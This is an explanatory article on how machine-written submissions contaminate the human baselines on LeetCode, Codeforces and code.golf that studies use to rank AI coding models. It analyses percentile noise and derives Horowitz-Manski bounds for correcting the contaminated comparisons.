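# Machine-written submissions in the human baselines used to judge AI coding ability

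## How models are compared with programmers on public coding platforms

Researchers often measure how well a large language model programs by comparing its code with code that people have submitted to public platforms such as LeetCode and Codeforces. The people's results are the human baseline, and the particular submissions or contestants that a study uses for this baseline are its reference pool. When a study reports that a model's code runs faster than 63% of submissions, or that a model outranks 85% of contestants, the figure is a percentage of that study's reference pool.

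Comparing models with programmers on public coding platforms is popular partly because the platforms test programs automatically and already hold results from very large numbers of people. For *FAIR*, a study of how AI is changing programming contests, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 64 million submissions from 336 Codeforces contests held between 2022 and 2025. But nobody verifies who or what wrote the code, and an unknown share of recent entries are machine-written, so these comparisons partly measure models against other models. A submission is machine-written if a language model produced all or most of its code, regardless of who sent it in.

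### Online judges and submission records

Coding platforms test submitted programs with a system called an online judge. *A Survey on Online Judge Systems and Their Applications* (2017) divides the judge's work into submission, assessment and scoring. A user chooses a problem and submits a program to solve it. The judge compiles the program if necessary and runs it on a set of tests, most of which the user cannot see. The verdict is "Accepted" if, on every test, the program runs without errors, stays within the time and memory limits, and produces a correct output. Other verdicts indicate a wrong answer, a crash, a failure to compile, or a program that exceeded the time or memory limit.

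People use LeetCode mainly to practice and to prepare for technical job interviews. Codeforces is the largest contest platform, and its regular rounds give contestants about two hours to solve roughly five problems. Both sites keep archives of old problems that anyone can attempt at any time.

Codeforces keeps a record of each attempt. According to the documentation of its public data interface, the record includes the author's account name, the problem, the programming language, the submission time, the number of tests passed, and the longest running time and highest memory use on any single test. Labels also distinguish official contestants from people practising or competing "virtually", meaning that they replay a past contest against the clock. The code becomes public once the contest is over. No field records how the author produced the code, so a student working alone, a student pasting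 in an answer from ChatGPT and a research team's automatic script all leave the same kind of record.

### Three kinds of comparison

The simplest comparison uses running time. When LeetCode accepts a solution, it shows a runtime percentile, the share of accepted submissions to the same problem that run more slowly, and a similar figure for memory. In *Performance Review on LLM for solving leetcode problems*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found a mean runtime percentile of 63 for OpenAI's o1-mini. Because the percentile covers only accepted solutions, it doesn't measure how often the model solves a problem.

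A contest rank depends on correctness. Researchers give a model the problems from a real contest, score its answers by the contest's rules and work out where it would have ranked in the final standings. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reports this comparison for AlphaCode, DeepMind's code-writing system, on ten Codeforces contests from December 2021. On average, AlphaCode would have ranked in the top 54.3%, slightly below the middle of the field.

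An Elo-style rating combines results from many contests into one number. Codeforces rates each contestant's relative skill, much as chess federations do, and updates the rating after each contest based on the contestant's rank and the other contestants' ratings. A model usually has no such history, so researchers estimate the rating that would best explain its ranks. In *CodeElo*, Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimated a rating of 1578 for o1-mini, above nearly 90% of human participants. The same model stood at the 63rd percentile on one measure and near the 90th on another because the measures capture different abilities and use different comparison pools.

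### The assumption that the pool is human

All these comparisons treat the pool as human, but few studies say so. Coignion, Quinton and Rouvoy (2024), in *A Performance Study of LLM-Generated Code on Leetcode*, used LeetCode's ranking on the stated assumption that people had made most of the earlier submissions. Wang and colleagues adopted the same assumption a year later without testing it. Studies of ratings tend to build the assumption into their notation. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, ranks a family of Nvidia models against "n real human participants" in 51 Codeforces contests from January to July 2025. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden biases in such ratings in *When Elo Lies*. They examined the order of submissions, the difficulty of the contests and the variation between runs of a model, but not whether the contestants of 2025 had submitted machine-written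 code.

This was a safe assumption for most of the platforms' history. GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types, entered technical preview on 29 June 2021, and ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) uses both dates to study how practice on Codeforces changed. The early models did much better on easy problems than on hard ones. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Programming Platforms?* (Billah, Roy and colleagues, 2024) found that the free version of ChatGPT solved 71% of a sample of 98 LeetCode problems but did poorly in Codeforces contests. So machine-written code could pass on LeetCode well before it could place high in a Codeforces round.

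Reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before answering, removed that limit, so a machine-written entry can now rank anywhere in a pool, including at the top. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's o1 reached a rating of 1807 in simulated Codeforces contests in September 2024, above 93% of competitors. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) placed its successor, o3, among the top 200 active participants worldwide. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) described a system that scored 535.4 out of 600 on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, where the best human contestant scored 498.27.

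How far to trust a pool therefore depends a good deal on its date. The programmers compared with AlphaCode in December 2021 had little useful AI help available. The contests in *CodeElo* ran from May to November 2024, so contestants had access to ChatGPT throughout and o1 towards the end. Those in *Nemotron-Cascade* had access to reasoning models throughout. A LeetCode percentile is harder to date because its pool keeps changing as new submissions arrive.

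### How machine-written code enters a pool

Machine-written submissions can most easily enter the human baselines through practice. Codeforces permits any use of AI outside contests, and AtCoder (2024), a Japanese contest platform, exempts practice on past problems from its restrictions, so a user can paste a problem into a chatbot and submit the answer without breaking a rule. However, the contestants whom Pan and colleagues interviewed and surveyed said they used models in training mostly for hints, explanations and debugging, which leaves much of the work to the person. Practice submissions most directly affect runtime percentiles, because LeetCode compares a solution with the other accepted submissions to the same problem, whether users sent them in during practice or a contest.

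Using AI to solve problems in a rated contest counts as cheating. In September 2024, Codeforces founder Mike Mirzayanov announced a rule that forbids contestants from giving a problem to an AI system and receiving code or a description of the solution. Yao describes the rule as unenforced, because Codeforces cannot verify that contestants comply. The platform checks for matching programs, but two people who prompt a model separately may well get different ones. It also removes some entries after a contest. *Goodbye 2025* (ink65536, 2026) reports that removals after a round at the end of 2025 moved its author from rank 3141 to 3017. The user blamed AI for all 124 removals, although matching code can also come from people sharing solutions. Any machine-written entry that isn't removed lowers the rank of everyone below it, and ratings depend on ranks.

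Researchers add machine-written code to a platform when they use it to test a model. Quan and colleagues used a script to submit solutions from 33 models to 387 Codeforces problems, with up to eight attempts per model on each problem, for a maximum of about 100,000 submissions. Wang and colleagues generated ten solutions per model for each problem at each of five randomness settings and submitted them to LeetCode automatically. The accepted solutions can then count as earlier submissions when researchers look up a percentile for a later study.

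Some teams make their entries easy to exclude from human baselines. Google DeepMind (2022) had permission from Codeforces to test AlphaCode there, and the AlphaCode paper names the three accounts used. Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) gives no account names for the successor system, though it describes a test on 77 problems from 12 Codeforces contests, with up to ten submissions per problem.

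A reader outside the company searched public submission histories and, within a day, found the accounts that AlphaCode 2 had almost certainly used. Each account name combined an adjective with a noun, usually an animal. Several of the accounts would start submitting at the same time to the same 12 contests, mostly between mid-October and November 2023, and together they usually made at least ten submissions per problem. One run reconstructed from these records had solved 43% of the problems, the same figure as in the technical report. A contributor to AlphaCode 2 then acknowledged that the team had been debugging in public on the platform.

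The latest of the 12 contests took place in June, months before the test, so these submissions could not change the official standings. But they did enter the archive from which other researchers collect "human" solutions. Researchers can avoid them by keeping only the entries of official contestants. Anyone who downloads every accepted program will also collect these submissions, unless there is a published list of accounts to exclude.

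### Machine-written and AI-assisted work

AI-assisted submissions fall between wholly human and machine-written code. A person writes them with a model's help on part of the work, such as a hint, a correction or a fragment of code. Yao similarly distinguishes learners who let AI substitute for their practice from those who use it to complement practice, and points out that both can submit equally polished programs. A record of the finished code may give little indication of how the learner used AI.

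Contest platforms have had to specify which uses of AI they allow. Codeforces lets contestants use AI to translate a problem statement, complete syntax and write routine code for input and output. It forbids using AI to get the central idea or repair a rejected program. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs*, which covers a series of optimisation contests from August 2026, allows code completion on the grounds that it does not substantially replace the contestant's own ideas and experiments.

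These rules concern the source of the idea, whereas a machine-written submission is defined by the source of its code, which can be different. One contestant might get the algorithm from a chatbot and type out the program by hand. The contestant wrote the code, but the contest rank mostly reflects the model. Another might solve the problem in Python and have a model translate the program into C++, a faster language. The idea is human, but a runtime percentile would largely measure the translation. Whether an assisted entry distorts a baseline therefore depends on which comparison a study makes.

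### What "human" should mean

If most programmers now use AI for some of their work, it is no longer obvious what a human baseline should measure. It could measure unaided skill, meaning what people can do with their own knowledge and no model. Most readers will assume it does when they read that a model beats human participants, or that a tool writes more efficient code than "the average human", as *GitHub Copilot* (2024) concludes from LeetCode percentiles. Unaided skill also remains useful as tools improve. Yao argues that AI still makes errors on tasks beyond its capabilities, and that catching them takes human expertise. AtCoder's organisers similarly wrote in *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC Due to the Rise of Generative AI* (2024) that merely using AI to solve contest problems has no value as proof of engineering skill.

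The other possible baseline is programmers working with whatever tools they normally use today. An employer choosing between a model and a member of staff for a task wants to know how the model compares with that person working as usual, probably with an AI assistant. In the same announcement, AtCoder concedes that generative AI is very hard to separate from the current programming environment. A person working with a model can also perform differently from either alone. Google DeepMind put AlphaCode 2 at the 85th percentile by itself and above the 90th when human programmers helped it filter its solutions.

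Both baselines are legitimate, but the second is a weaker measure of progress because it changes as the models do. If everyone submitted one model's output, that model would land in the middle of the pool however good it was. Existing pools have a worse problem, because they mix people who used no AI, a little AI or only AI, in proportions that nobody recorded. They therefore represent neither unaided skill nor any defined way of working with tools. Measuring both would require separate pools. AtCoder is considering something similar for its longer optimisation contests, and in July 2026 it asked users about splitting these contests into a human-only division and one with AI.

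### Baseline contamination and test leakage

Baseline contamination is the presence of machine-written or AI-assisted submissions in a reference pool that a study treats as human. It differs from test leakage, in which a model has seen the test problems or their solutions during training. Leakage generally raises the model's own score. Contamination changes the standard the model is compared with, and can make the model look better or worse, depending on whether the machine-written entries are weaker or stronger than the human ones. Studies usually guard against leakage by choosing recent problems, as Quan and colleagues did, but the human solutions to those problems date from a period when AI was widely used. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) compares human and AI code using CodeContests, a collection of problems and solutions from 2021. Its human solutions are less likely to be AI-assisted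 because of their age, but the models under test may have seen both the problems and the solutions in training. Newer collections such as *CodeElo* reduce the risk of leakage but, according to the same study, include no human solutions to the same tasks.

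## Reading a runtime percentile: the LeetCode studies

A runtime percentile is the easiest human comparison to get from LeetCode, but it depends on the other submissions as well as on the program, and on how fast the judge happened to run each of them. For *A Performance Study of LLM-Generated Code on Leetcode*, Coignion, Quinton and Rouvoy submitted the same programs at the start and end of their tests, and the average percentile fell from 77 to 54.

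### The 2023 experiment

The three researchers tested GitHub Copilot and 17 open code-writing models that they ran themselves. They chose 204 LeetCode problems (56 easy, 104 medium and 44 hard) published after 1 January 2023, because the open models' training data was older than that. In an earlier test on 300 popular older problems, success rates were about ten times higher, which the team attributed mainly to test leakage.

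Each open model wrote ten Python solutions to every problem at each of six temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Copilot has no such setting, so it wrote only ten solutions per problem. Together the models produced 210,120 programs. The team discarded programs that failed the examples in the problem statement, then programs that LeetCode's judge marked incorrect, and finally programs that crashed or ran for more than ten seconds on large inputs on the team's own machine. That left 7,481 valid programs, or 3.6%. StarCoder, the most successful model, solved a problem at the first attempt only 9.5% of the time.

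To compare models with people, the team used the LeetCode percentiles of CodeGen-6B, the second model it tested, because Copilot, the first, had too few solutions. On average, CodeGen-6B's accepted solutions ran faster than 73% of earlier submissions, and some ran faster than 95%. The researchers concluded that models write faster code, on average, than people do on LeetCode.

That conclusion depends on the team's assumption that most of the earlier submissions were human. The team also warned that it knew nothing about the population behind the percentile. The choice of problems made the assumption riskier, because every submission to a problem from 2023 came after ChatGPT's release.

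### Noise in LeetCode's timings

LeetCode doesn't time programs very consistently. Coignion and colleagues repeatedly timed one human-written solution to each problem, both on LeetCode and on their own machine. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the times divided by their mean) was 0.089 on LeetCode and 0.035 on their machine, so LeetCode's times varied about two and a half times as much.

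LeetCode's times also correlated weakly with the local ones. The correlation across the models' solutions to a problem averaged 0.28, although it exceeded 0.8 for some problems. On one easy problem, the solutions formed four distinct speed groups on the local machine, but LeetCode's times did not separate them. Noise may not be the only reason. The local tests used three inputs per problem, most with over 100,000 elements, and LeetCode's tests may put less weight on such large inputs. Fast and slow algorithms often take about the same time on small inputs.

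A larger, more recent check gave a similar result. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) ranked models by the speed, memory use and energy use of their code. The team had planned to use LeetCode's timings and submitted each program five times. For the 1,268 programs that LeetCode accepted all five times, the longest runtime was typically 1.26 times the shortest, and 8.5 times in the worst case. The team measured the programs on a dedicated machine instead. LeetCode's memory readings varied much less, with a typical ratio of 1.05.

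A 26% difference in running time can change a program's percentile a lot, because accepted programs often finish within a few milliseconds of each other. Rua and colleagues found a measurable difference between fast and slow submissions on only 886 of the 1,973 LeetCode problems they started with. On the others, a brief delay on the judge can rank a program below a large share of the other submissions.

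LeetCode users have also noticed that the same code can get very different runtime percentiles. In the forum post *Constructive Feedback*, a user describes submitting one program three times and beating 10%, then 30%, then 97% of users. Another user reports in *LeetCode Percentiles* that identical code went from 6% to 75%, and a C# programmer saw values between 40% and 98% in *Code submission details*. People tend to write such posts when a result surprises them, so these are probably extreme cases.

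Averaging over a few hundred solutions removes much of the random error, so the mean can be fairly steady even if each percentile is unreliable. But noise also tends to pull averages towards 50, because it sometimes ranks fast programs below slow ones. This makes good and bad models look more alike than they are.

### Why Copilot fell from 77 to 54

Random noise is unlikely to explain Copilot's fall. Of the 2,040 programs Copilot wrote, 9.2% were valid. That is nearly 190 solutions, and random errors in that many timings should largely cancel. Something must have shifted most of the percentiles in the same direction.

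The researchers blamed their own submissions. They reasoned that LeetCode ranks a program against everything it has accepted before, so submitting thousands of solutions had changed the pool. The other models' percentiles also declined during the tests, which fits this explanation. If it were right, the retest would directly measure how much machine-written code had distorted a human baseline.

The numbers make that doubtful. Suppose a pool holds 100 submissions and Copilot's program is faster than 77 of them. For those 77 to become 54% of the pool, it has to grow to about 143, and all 43 new submissions have to be faster than Copilot's program. New submissions would then make up at least 30% of the pool (1 − 54/77). The share would have to be higher if any of them were slower than Copilot's program, because those would raise its percentile.

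The team's 7,481 valid solutions come to about 37 per problem. They could make up 30% of a problem's pool only if the pool had held fewer than 90 submissions beforehand. The team discarded another 4,930 programs only at the last stage, which ran on its own machine, so LeetCode may have accepted many of them. Counting them all raises the limit to about 140 earlier submissions.

The solutions were not spread evenly across problems, since the models mostly solved the same easier ones. If all 7,481 had fallen on the 40 or so problems Copilot could solve, there would have been about 187 on each, enough to shift a pool of 440. The 17 other models could have contributed at most 1,020 solutions to any one problem. Even if LeetCode had accepted all of them and all had been faster than Copilot's, the earlier pool could have held no more than about 2,400 submissions.

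LeetCode's pools are probably larger than that, at least for the easier problems. The site releases new problems in contests, so submissions start to accumulate on the first day. The four LeetCode contests that Billah and colleagues replayed with chatbots in 2024 each had 22,688 to 29,736 participants. In one of them, an entry that solved two of the four problems came 9,999th, so almost 10,000 people had done at least as well. LeetCode compares a program only with others in the same language, and the contests of 2023 may have been smaller. Still, it seems very unlikely that an easy problem would have only 90 Python submissions, and people continue to submit solutions after the contest ends.

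The calculation so far assumes that the other models' programs were all faster than Copilot's, but the team measured almost no difference in speed between models, with an average gap of 0.024 standard deviations. About half of the added programs should therefore have been slower than a typical Copilot solution. In that case, the added programs would have to make up about 85% of the pool to bring the percentile down to 54, or nearly six new submissions for every old one.

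The explanation could still work if LeetCode ranked programs against a small sample of recent submissions. The team's programs might then have filled most of the sample, and Copilot's programs would have been compared mainly with other models' programs of similar speed. That would give Copilot a score of about 50, close to the 54 it got. But Rua and colleagues describe the distribution as built from the running times of users' accepted submissions and don't mention such a sample.

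Other users' submissions could also have changed the pools. Some of the problems were only months old, so their pools may have been growing quickly. Growth would lower a percentile only if the new submissions were generally faster than the earlier ones. Such fast submissions might be machine-written, or they might come from people copying the best published solutions.

If LeetCode's judge slows down, every new program looks worse, even if no one else has submitted anything new, because LeetCode compares its running time with times it recorded earlier. Two users describe something like this. In *JavaScript Runtime Distribution*, a user whose running times normally fell inside the distribution reported that they had been far to the slow side of it for a month. In *Is there something wrong with the runtime of python programs?*, another user copied LeetCode's own example of a 50-millisecond solution,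 submitted it and got a very slow time.

The 2023 experiment gives a similar hint. LeetCode reported lower memory use for the same solutions as the tests went on, with a correlation of −0.24 between date and memory use. The programs had not changed, so the judge or its measurements probably had. A change in judge speed is therefore the most likely single cause of Copilot's fall, though the evidence is indirect. Sorting the running times of the human-written reference solutions by date would help test this explanation.

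Whatever the cause, a 23-point change is as large as the effect the team wanted to measure. CodeGen-6B scored 73 early in the tests. If the team had tested it last and its score had fallen as much as Copilot's, it would have scored about 50, and the models would have looked no faster than the people they were compared with. The retest is therefore strong evidence that percentiles from different dates are not comparable, though it is weak evidence that machine-written submissions lowered them.

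### The later studies

In 2024, Billah and colleagues tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI on 98 LeetCode problems. The chatbots wrote in C++ and had up to five attempts at each problem, receiving the judge's error message after each failure. On average, their accepted solutions ran faster than 63.1% of users' solutions and used less memory than 51.1%. Gemini's were the fastest, at 65.8%.

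Wang and colleagues reported a mean of 63 for o1-mini in February 2025, almost the same as the chatbots' average, although o1-mini was a much stronger model. It is hard to tell what that figure covers, because they give the number of problems as 204 in one place, 2,014 in another and about 2,100 in a third, and their table of success rates leaves out o1-mini.

*EvoCodeBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed results. It tested seven models, among the best available at the start of 2026, on 100 recent LeetCode problems, each in five programming languages. The table gives the average runtime percentile of each model's accepted solutions, with the number of problems solved in brackets.

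| Model | Python | C++ | Java | Go | Kotlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 68.1 (84) | 71.9 (90) | 66.1 (91) | 75.1 (90) | 88.4 (78) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.7 (79) | 70.1 (78) | 71.0 (81) | 75.0 (73) | 87.5 (82) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.3 (79) | 68.0 (84) | 71.0 (84) | 76.2 (82) | 83.5 (75) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.8 (82) | 64.1 (85) | 59.5 (87) | 72.9 (84) | 83.2 (83) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.1 (42) | 56.2 (41) | 58.0 (41) | 57.1 (44) | 81.6 (42) |
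| Grok 4.1 Fast | 49.9 (73) | 58.6 (79) | 53.0 (73) | 66.8 (69) | 78.1 (62) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.0 (34) | 73.1 (11) | 57.4 (11) | 62.7 (7) | 58.3 (7) |

All but one of the 35 averages are above 50, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that strong models are competitive with people on efficiency. They describe the pool throughout as the distribution of human submissions, but that assumption was much less safe by 2026 than in 2023, especially for recent problems.

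### Accepted solutions only

The C++ column shows that a percentile can be misleading without a success rate. DeepSeek-V3.2 has the highest average, 73.1, but it solved only 11 problems. GPT-5.2 solved 90 and averaged 71.9. If unsolved problems counted as zero, DeepSeek-V3.2 would average 8 and GPT-5.2 would average 65. Zhang and colleagues point out this selection effect and recommend reading the percentile and success rate together.

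The effect can even hide slowness. Claude Sonnet 4.5's Python programs exceeded LeetCode's time limit on 37 of the 100 problems, and its average of 61.1 excludes these programs, which were its slowest. The 73 for CodeGen-6B has the same weakness. That model succeeded in only 4.5% of its attempts, even at its best temperature, and with ten attempts per problem it solved only about 23 of the 204 problems.

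The human side of the comparison is selective too. It leaves out people who tried a problem and failed, as well as the programs they abandoned. A result of 63% therefore means that when the model's program was correct, it was on average faster than 63% of the other correct programs in the same language, not that the model was faster than 63% of programmers.

### Why stronger models do not score higher

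Models improved greatly between 2023 and 2026, but their runtime percentiles hardly changed. CodeGen-6B, which failed nearly every problem, scored in the 73rd percentile. The free chatbots of 2024 scored 63, as did o1-mini. The seven models in EvoCodeBench averaged 64 in Python.

Baseline contamination would produce this pattern, since each new model's solutions would be ranked against a larger share of solutions written by other models. Several other causes would produce it too.

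A model can get better at solving problems without writing faster code. Coignion and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.08 between a model's success rate on a problem and the running time of its solutions. The PerfArena results suggest the same for the models of late 2026, and they don't rely on a pool of human submissions that could be contaminated. Rua and colleagues ran solutions to 99 LeetCode problems from 13 models on a single machine. Twelve of the models solved more than 90% of the tasks, but the slowest model's programs took 1.6 times as long on average as those of GPT-6 Astra, the fastest. More successful models tended to write faster code, but the link was not statistically significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons.

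Stronger models also solve harder problems, and LeetCode compares a solution only with those of people who solved the same problem. A weak model's percentile comes from easy problems that nearly everyone can solve, while the people who solve hard problems are likely to be better programmers. A model's average percentile can therefore stay the same, or even fall, as its code improves.

The percentile also depends on how researchers run the model. Zhang and colleagues tested a second version of Gemini 3 Flash that could review and revise its code up to three times. Its average percentile rose by 30.8% in C++, from 68 to about 89, and by 24.4% in Java, from 71 to about 88. In C++ it solved 99 problems instead of 84. Even a percentile of 100 on each of the 15 extra problems would have raised the average only to about 73, so the code or the timings must also have changed on problems that the simpler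 version had already solved. This change in procedure moved the model's percentile by more than the difference between the 2023 and 2026 studies.

The memory results give a little evidence against heavy contamination. If a pool consisted mostly of code like the tested models' code, the models should score near the 50th percentile for both speed and memory. In Python, the seven models in EvoCodeBench scored between 50 and 73 for speed but only between 22 and 38 for memory. Most submissions in the pool therefore used less memory than the models' code, which suggests that the pool contained a different sort of code. A change in LeetCode's memory readings could also have produced the low scores, but only if the readings rose over time. They fell during the 2023 tests, which would raise a new submission's percentile.

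The high scores in Kotlin are harder to interpret. Six of the seven models scored between 78 and 88 in Kotlin, well above their results in the other languages, although most solved no more problems in it. Kotlin is much less popular than Python, so perhaps fewer people submit machine-written code in it and a larger share of the pool is human-written. It is just as possible that Kotlin users on LeetCode care less about speed, or that a small pool contains few highly tuned solutions.

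A firm conclusion would need studies that differ only in date, but these differ in almost everything. The 2023 and 2025 experiments used Python, the chatbots wrote C++, and EvoCodeBench covers five languages. Two studies used only recent problems, and the others drew on LeetCode's archive. The chatbots received error messages and tried again, whereas most of the other models did not. The judge may also have changed between studies, as it seems to have done during one of them. The flat percentiles are compatible with pools full of machine-written code or pools with very little. Resubmitting a fixed set of old programs every few months would be more informative, especially if someone also timed them on a machine that doesn't change.

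### A "live" human baseline

In *CodeGolf Bench*, Padwal (2025) presents a changing pool of solutions as an advantage, though it looks like a defect in the LeetCode studies. The benchmark uses code.golf, a site where people compete to solve problems with the shortest program. It offers 115 problems in 60 languages. Padwal tested nine models in Python and C++, with ten attempts at each problem, and ranked their programs by length against the solutions on the site. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an average percentile of 71 across the two languages.

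The scoring avoids two of LeetCode's weaknesses. A program that fails the tests gets a percentile of zero, so a model can't get a high average by solving only a few problems. A program's length in characters is also the same every time it is measured, so a busy server can't change its rank.

Padwal criticises earlier benchmarks for comparing models with a snapshot of human performance, and argues that a continuously updated baseline will follow people as they improve. That is true only if people write the new solutions, and Padwal describes no check on who or what wrote them and no rule on code.golf about the use of AI. The only problem Padwal acknowledges with the baseline is that some languages may have too few submissions.

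Baselines for short programs may be particularly exposed to machine-written submissions. A user can ask a model for a compact solution, remove a few characters by hand and submit the result, which would then count as human performance. Testing models can also add machine-written programs. Padwal's design allows for up to 20,700 (nine models, two languages, 115 problems and ten attempts), and any that the site kept would join the baseline for the next test. Padwal notes that researchers can run the platform on their own server, which would keep their models' programs out of the public pool.

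Solutions on code.golf are private unless the submitter makes them public. Padwal counts this as protection against test leakage, since models cannot train on unpublished answers. It also prevents outside researchers from examining the code for signs of machine authorship. LeetCode's percentiles have a similar limitation, because the site does not provide the programs behind them. To correct such a percentile, researchers have to estimate how many of those programs are machine-written and how fast they run.

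## Calculating how far machine-written entries move a percentile

How far machine-written entries move a runtime percentile depends on their share of the pool and on how often the tested model's program runs faster than they do. A researcher who knows both can calculate the percentile among human entries alone. A researcher who knows only the share can still calculate the highest and lowest values that percentile could take.

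### The mixture formula

Suppose, for illustration, that a LeetCode problem has 1,000 accepted submissions, 700 written by people and 300 by language models. A new model's program runs faster than 630 of them, so its percentile is 63, the same as the average Wang and colleagues reported for o1-mini. If 120 of those 630 slower submissions are machine-written, the program beats 510 of the 700 human ones, or about 73%.

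To generalise, let π be the machine share and P the fraction of the whole pool that the model beats. It beats a fraction H of the human entries and a fraction M of the machine-written ones. Human entries make up 1 − π of the pool, so they contribute (1 − π)H to the percentile, and the machine-written entries contribute πM:

P = (1 − π)H + πM

LeetCode supplies P, but the study wants H. Subtracting πM from both sides and dividing by 1 − π gives:

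H = (P − πM) / (1 − π)

With P at 63%, π at 30% and M at 40%, H is (0.63 − 0.12) / 0.7, or about 73%, as before. If M is 80% instead, the model beats 240 machine-written entries and only 390 human ones, so H falls to about 56%.

The first equation applies the law of total probability, so it holds for any pool. For the same reason, it gives no information about H by itself. *Skip sequencing* (2008), a paper on questionnaire design, calls this kind of mixture model "a formalism without content" until someone adds outside information. Here that means at least an upper limit on π, based on evidence other than the percentile.

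### Which way the error goes

Subtracting P from the formula for H gives the size and direction of the error:

H − P = π(P − M) / (1 − π)

If the model beats machine-written entries less often than it beats the pool as a whole (M is below P), the published percentile understates the model's lead over people. If M is above P, the percentile overstates that lead.

A percentile probably understates the share of human entries a model beats when the machine-written entries come from models about as good as the one under test. On a recent problem, for example, users may have pasted in code from current models. The tested model would then beat about half of those entries, and a percentile of 63 would mean it beat 69% of the human ones. The gap grows if users also ask for faster code. In EvoCodeBench, Gemini 3 Flash's percentile rose sharply when it could revise its programs, so a model that gets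 only one try could easily lose to most entries made that way.

A model's percentile is more likely to be overstated on an older problem that attracted many submissions from early chatbots. *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (Chen et al., 2025) cites the EffiBench benchmark, in which GPT-4's programs took on average 3.12 times as long to run as human reference solutions. Reference solutions are probably better than typical submissions, so this doesn't show that GPT-4's programs were slower than those of ordinary users. But it suggests that a newer model could beat a large majority of the early chatbot entries. If it beat 80% of them, its percentile would fall from 63 to 56 once those entries were removed.

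The direction of the bias depends on whether M is above or below P, so the same pool can bias two measures in opposite directions. The models in EvoCodeBench mostly scored above 50 for speed in Python but well below 50 for memory. Suppose 30% of the pool was code much like theirs, so that M was 50% on both measures. A speed percentile of 63 would then mean that a model beat 69% of human entries, and a memory percentile of 30 would mean that it beat only 21%. Machine-written code that resembles the tested model's code moves every percentile towards 50, which makes both strengths and weaknesses look smaller than they are.

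The error scales with π / (1 − π), which grows faster than π. If P is 63% and M is 40%, the error is under 3 points at a machine share of 10%, about 10 points at 30%, and 23 points at 50%.

### Bounds when M is unknown

M is often unknown, but it must be between 0 and 100%. If the model in the example beat none of the 300 machine-written entries, all 630 of its wins came against people, and H is 90%. If it beat all 300, only 330 wins came against people, and H is about 47%. In general, H lies between (P − π) / (1 − π) and P / (1 − π), except that it can't go below 0 or above 100%.

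The table shows H for a published percentile of 63.

| Machine share (π) | H if M = 40% | H if M = 80% | H if M is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 61% | 59–70% |
| 20% | 69% | 59% | 54–79% |
| 30% | 73% | 56% | 47–90% |
| 50% | 86% | 46% | 26–100% |

These bounds are a case of a general result by the economists Horowitz and Manski in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (1995). The working paper for that article, *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (1992), proves that the bounds are as narrow as the data allow and applies them to a US income survey in which the Census Bureau had filled in missing answers. In the published figures, 51.5% of households had incomes below $30,000, and at most 12.1% of households had incomplete answers. The share below $30,000 among households that answered fully therefore had to be between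 44.8% and 58.6%.

Bounds are the right answer because every value between them fits the LeetCode data equally well. Reporting 63% as the share of human entries beaten assumes that M is exactly 63%, unless the pool contains no machine-written code. The midpoint of the range is no better justified. Testing more problems reduces random error but provides no information about M.

The bounds require a researcher to commit to a maximum machine share, while a single figure does not. Horowitz and Manski argue that without such a maximum, nobody can tell how wrong the single figure might be. The calculation needs only the maximum, so a researcher who can say only that π is at most 30% gets the same range, 47% to 90%, as if it were exactly 30%. Any smaller share gives a narrower range inside that one.

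Even wide bounds can show that a model beats more than half of the human entries. They do so whenever P is above (1 + π) / 2. For a percentile of 63, this requires a machine share below 26%. Once the share reaches 63%, H could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the percentile provides no information about how the model compares with people.

Partly verified data can narrow the range. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of this kind of method, describes extensions of Horowitz and Manski's results to such data. On a coding platform, submission dates could help verify some entries. If half of a pool predates GitHub Copilot, the machine share can't be much above 50%.

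### The people who submitted machine-written code

H describes the human-written entries in the pool, not everyone who submitted something. People who submitted machine-written code might have written faster or slower programs than the others if they had worked without a machine. Horowitz and Manski call a sample "contaminated" if the errors are unrelated to the values being measured, and "corrupted" if they may be related.

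For a corrupted sample, the bounds are wider, at P − π and P + π. In the example, the model would beat between 33% and 93% of the submitters if all of them had written their own code. The range for the income survey also widens, to between 39.4% and 63.6%, when it covers the households that didn't answer fully.

In the survey by Pan and colleagues, contestants with lower ratings used language models more, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). If the same is true on LeetCode, the remaining human entries come from a somewhat stronger group than the platform's users as a whole, so H would understate the model's lead over those users.

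### Measuring M

M is easier to measure than most of the other unknowns because a researcher can generate machine-written entries. The researcher gives the same problems, in the same programming language, to models that users probably relied on while the pool was forming, and keeps the programs that the judge accepts. M is the share of these programs that run more slowly than the tested model's, averaged over the problems.

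The prompts should resemble those of real users, who often just paste in the problem. People interviewed by Pan and colleagues said that cheaters delete comments or rename variables to hide where their code came from. These edits hardly affect running time, so unedited output is a fair substitute for the edited code.

P includes the noise in LeetCode's timings, so M has to include it too. Suppose the tested model beats 80% of the sample on a quiet machine but only 70% on LeetCode, where random delays reverse some of the results. The correct H is then 60%, while using the quiet-machine figure would give 56%. The safest method is to submit the sample to LeetCode in the same period as the tested model's programs and compare the running times LeetCode reports. This adds machine-written entries to the pool, so the researcher should record the tested model's percentiles first and keep the sample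 small.

Random error in M is fairly minor. With 100 unrelated problems, M's standard error is at most 5 percentage points, which becomes an error of about 2 points in H when the machine share is 30%.

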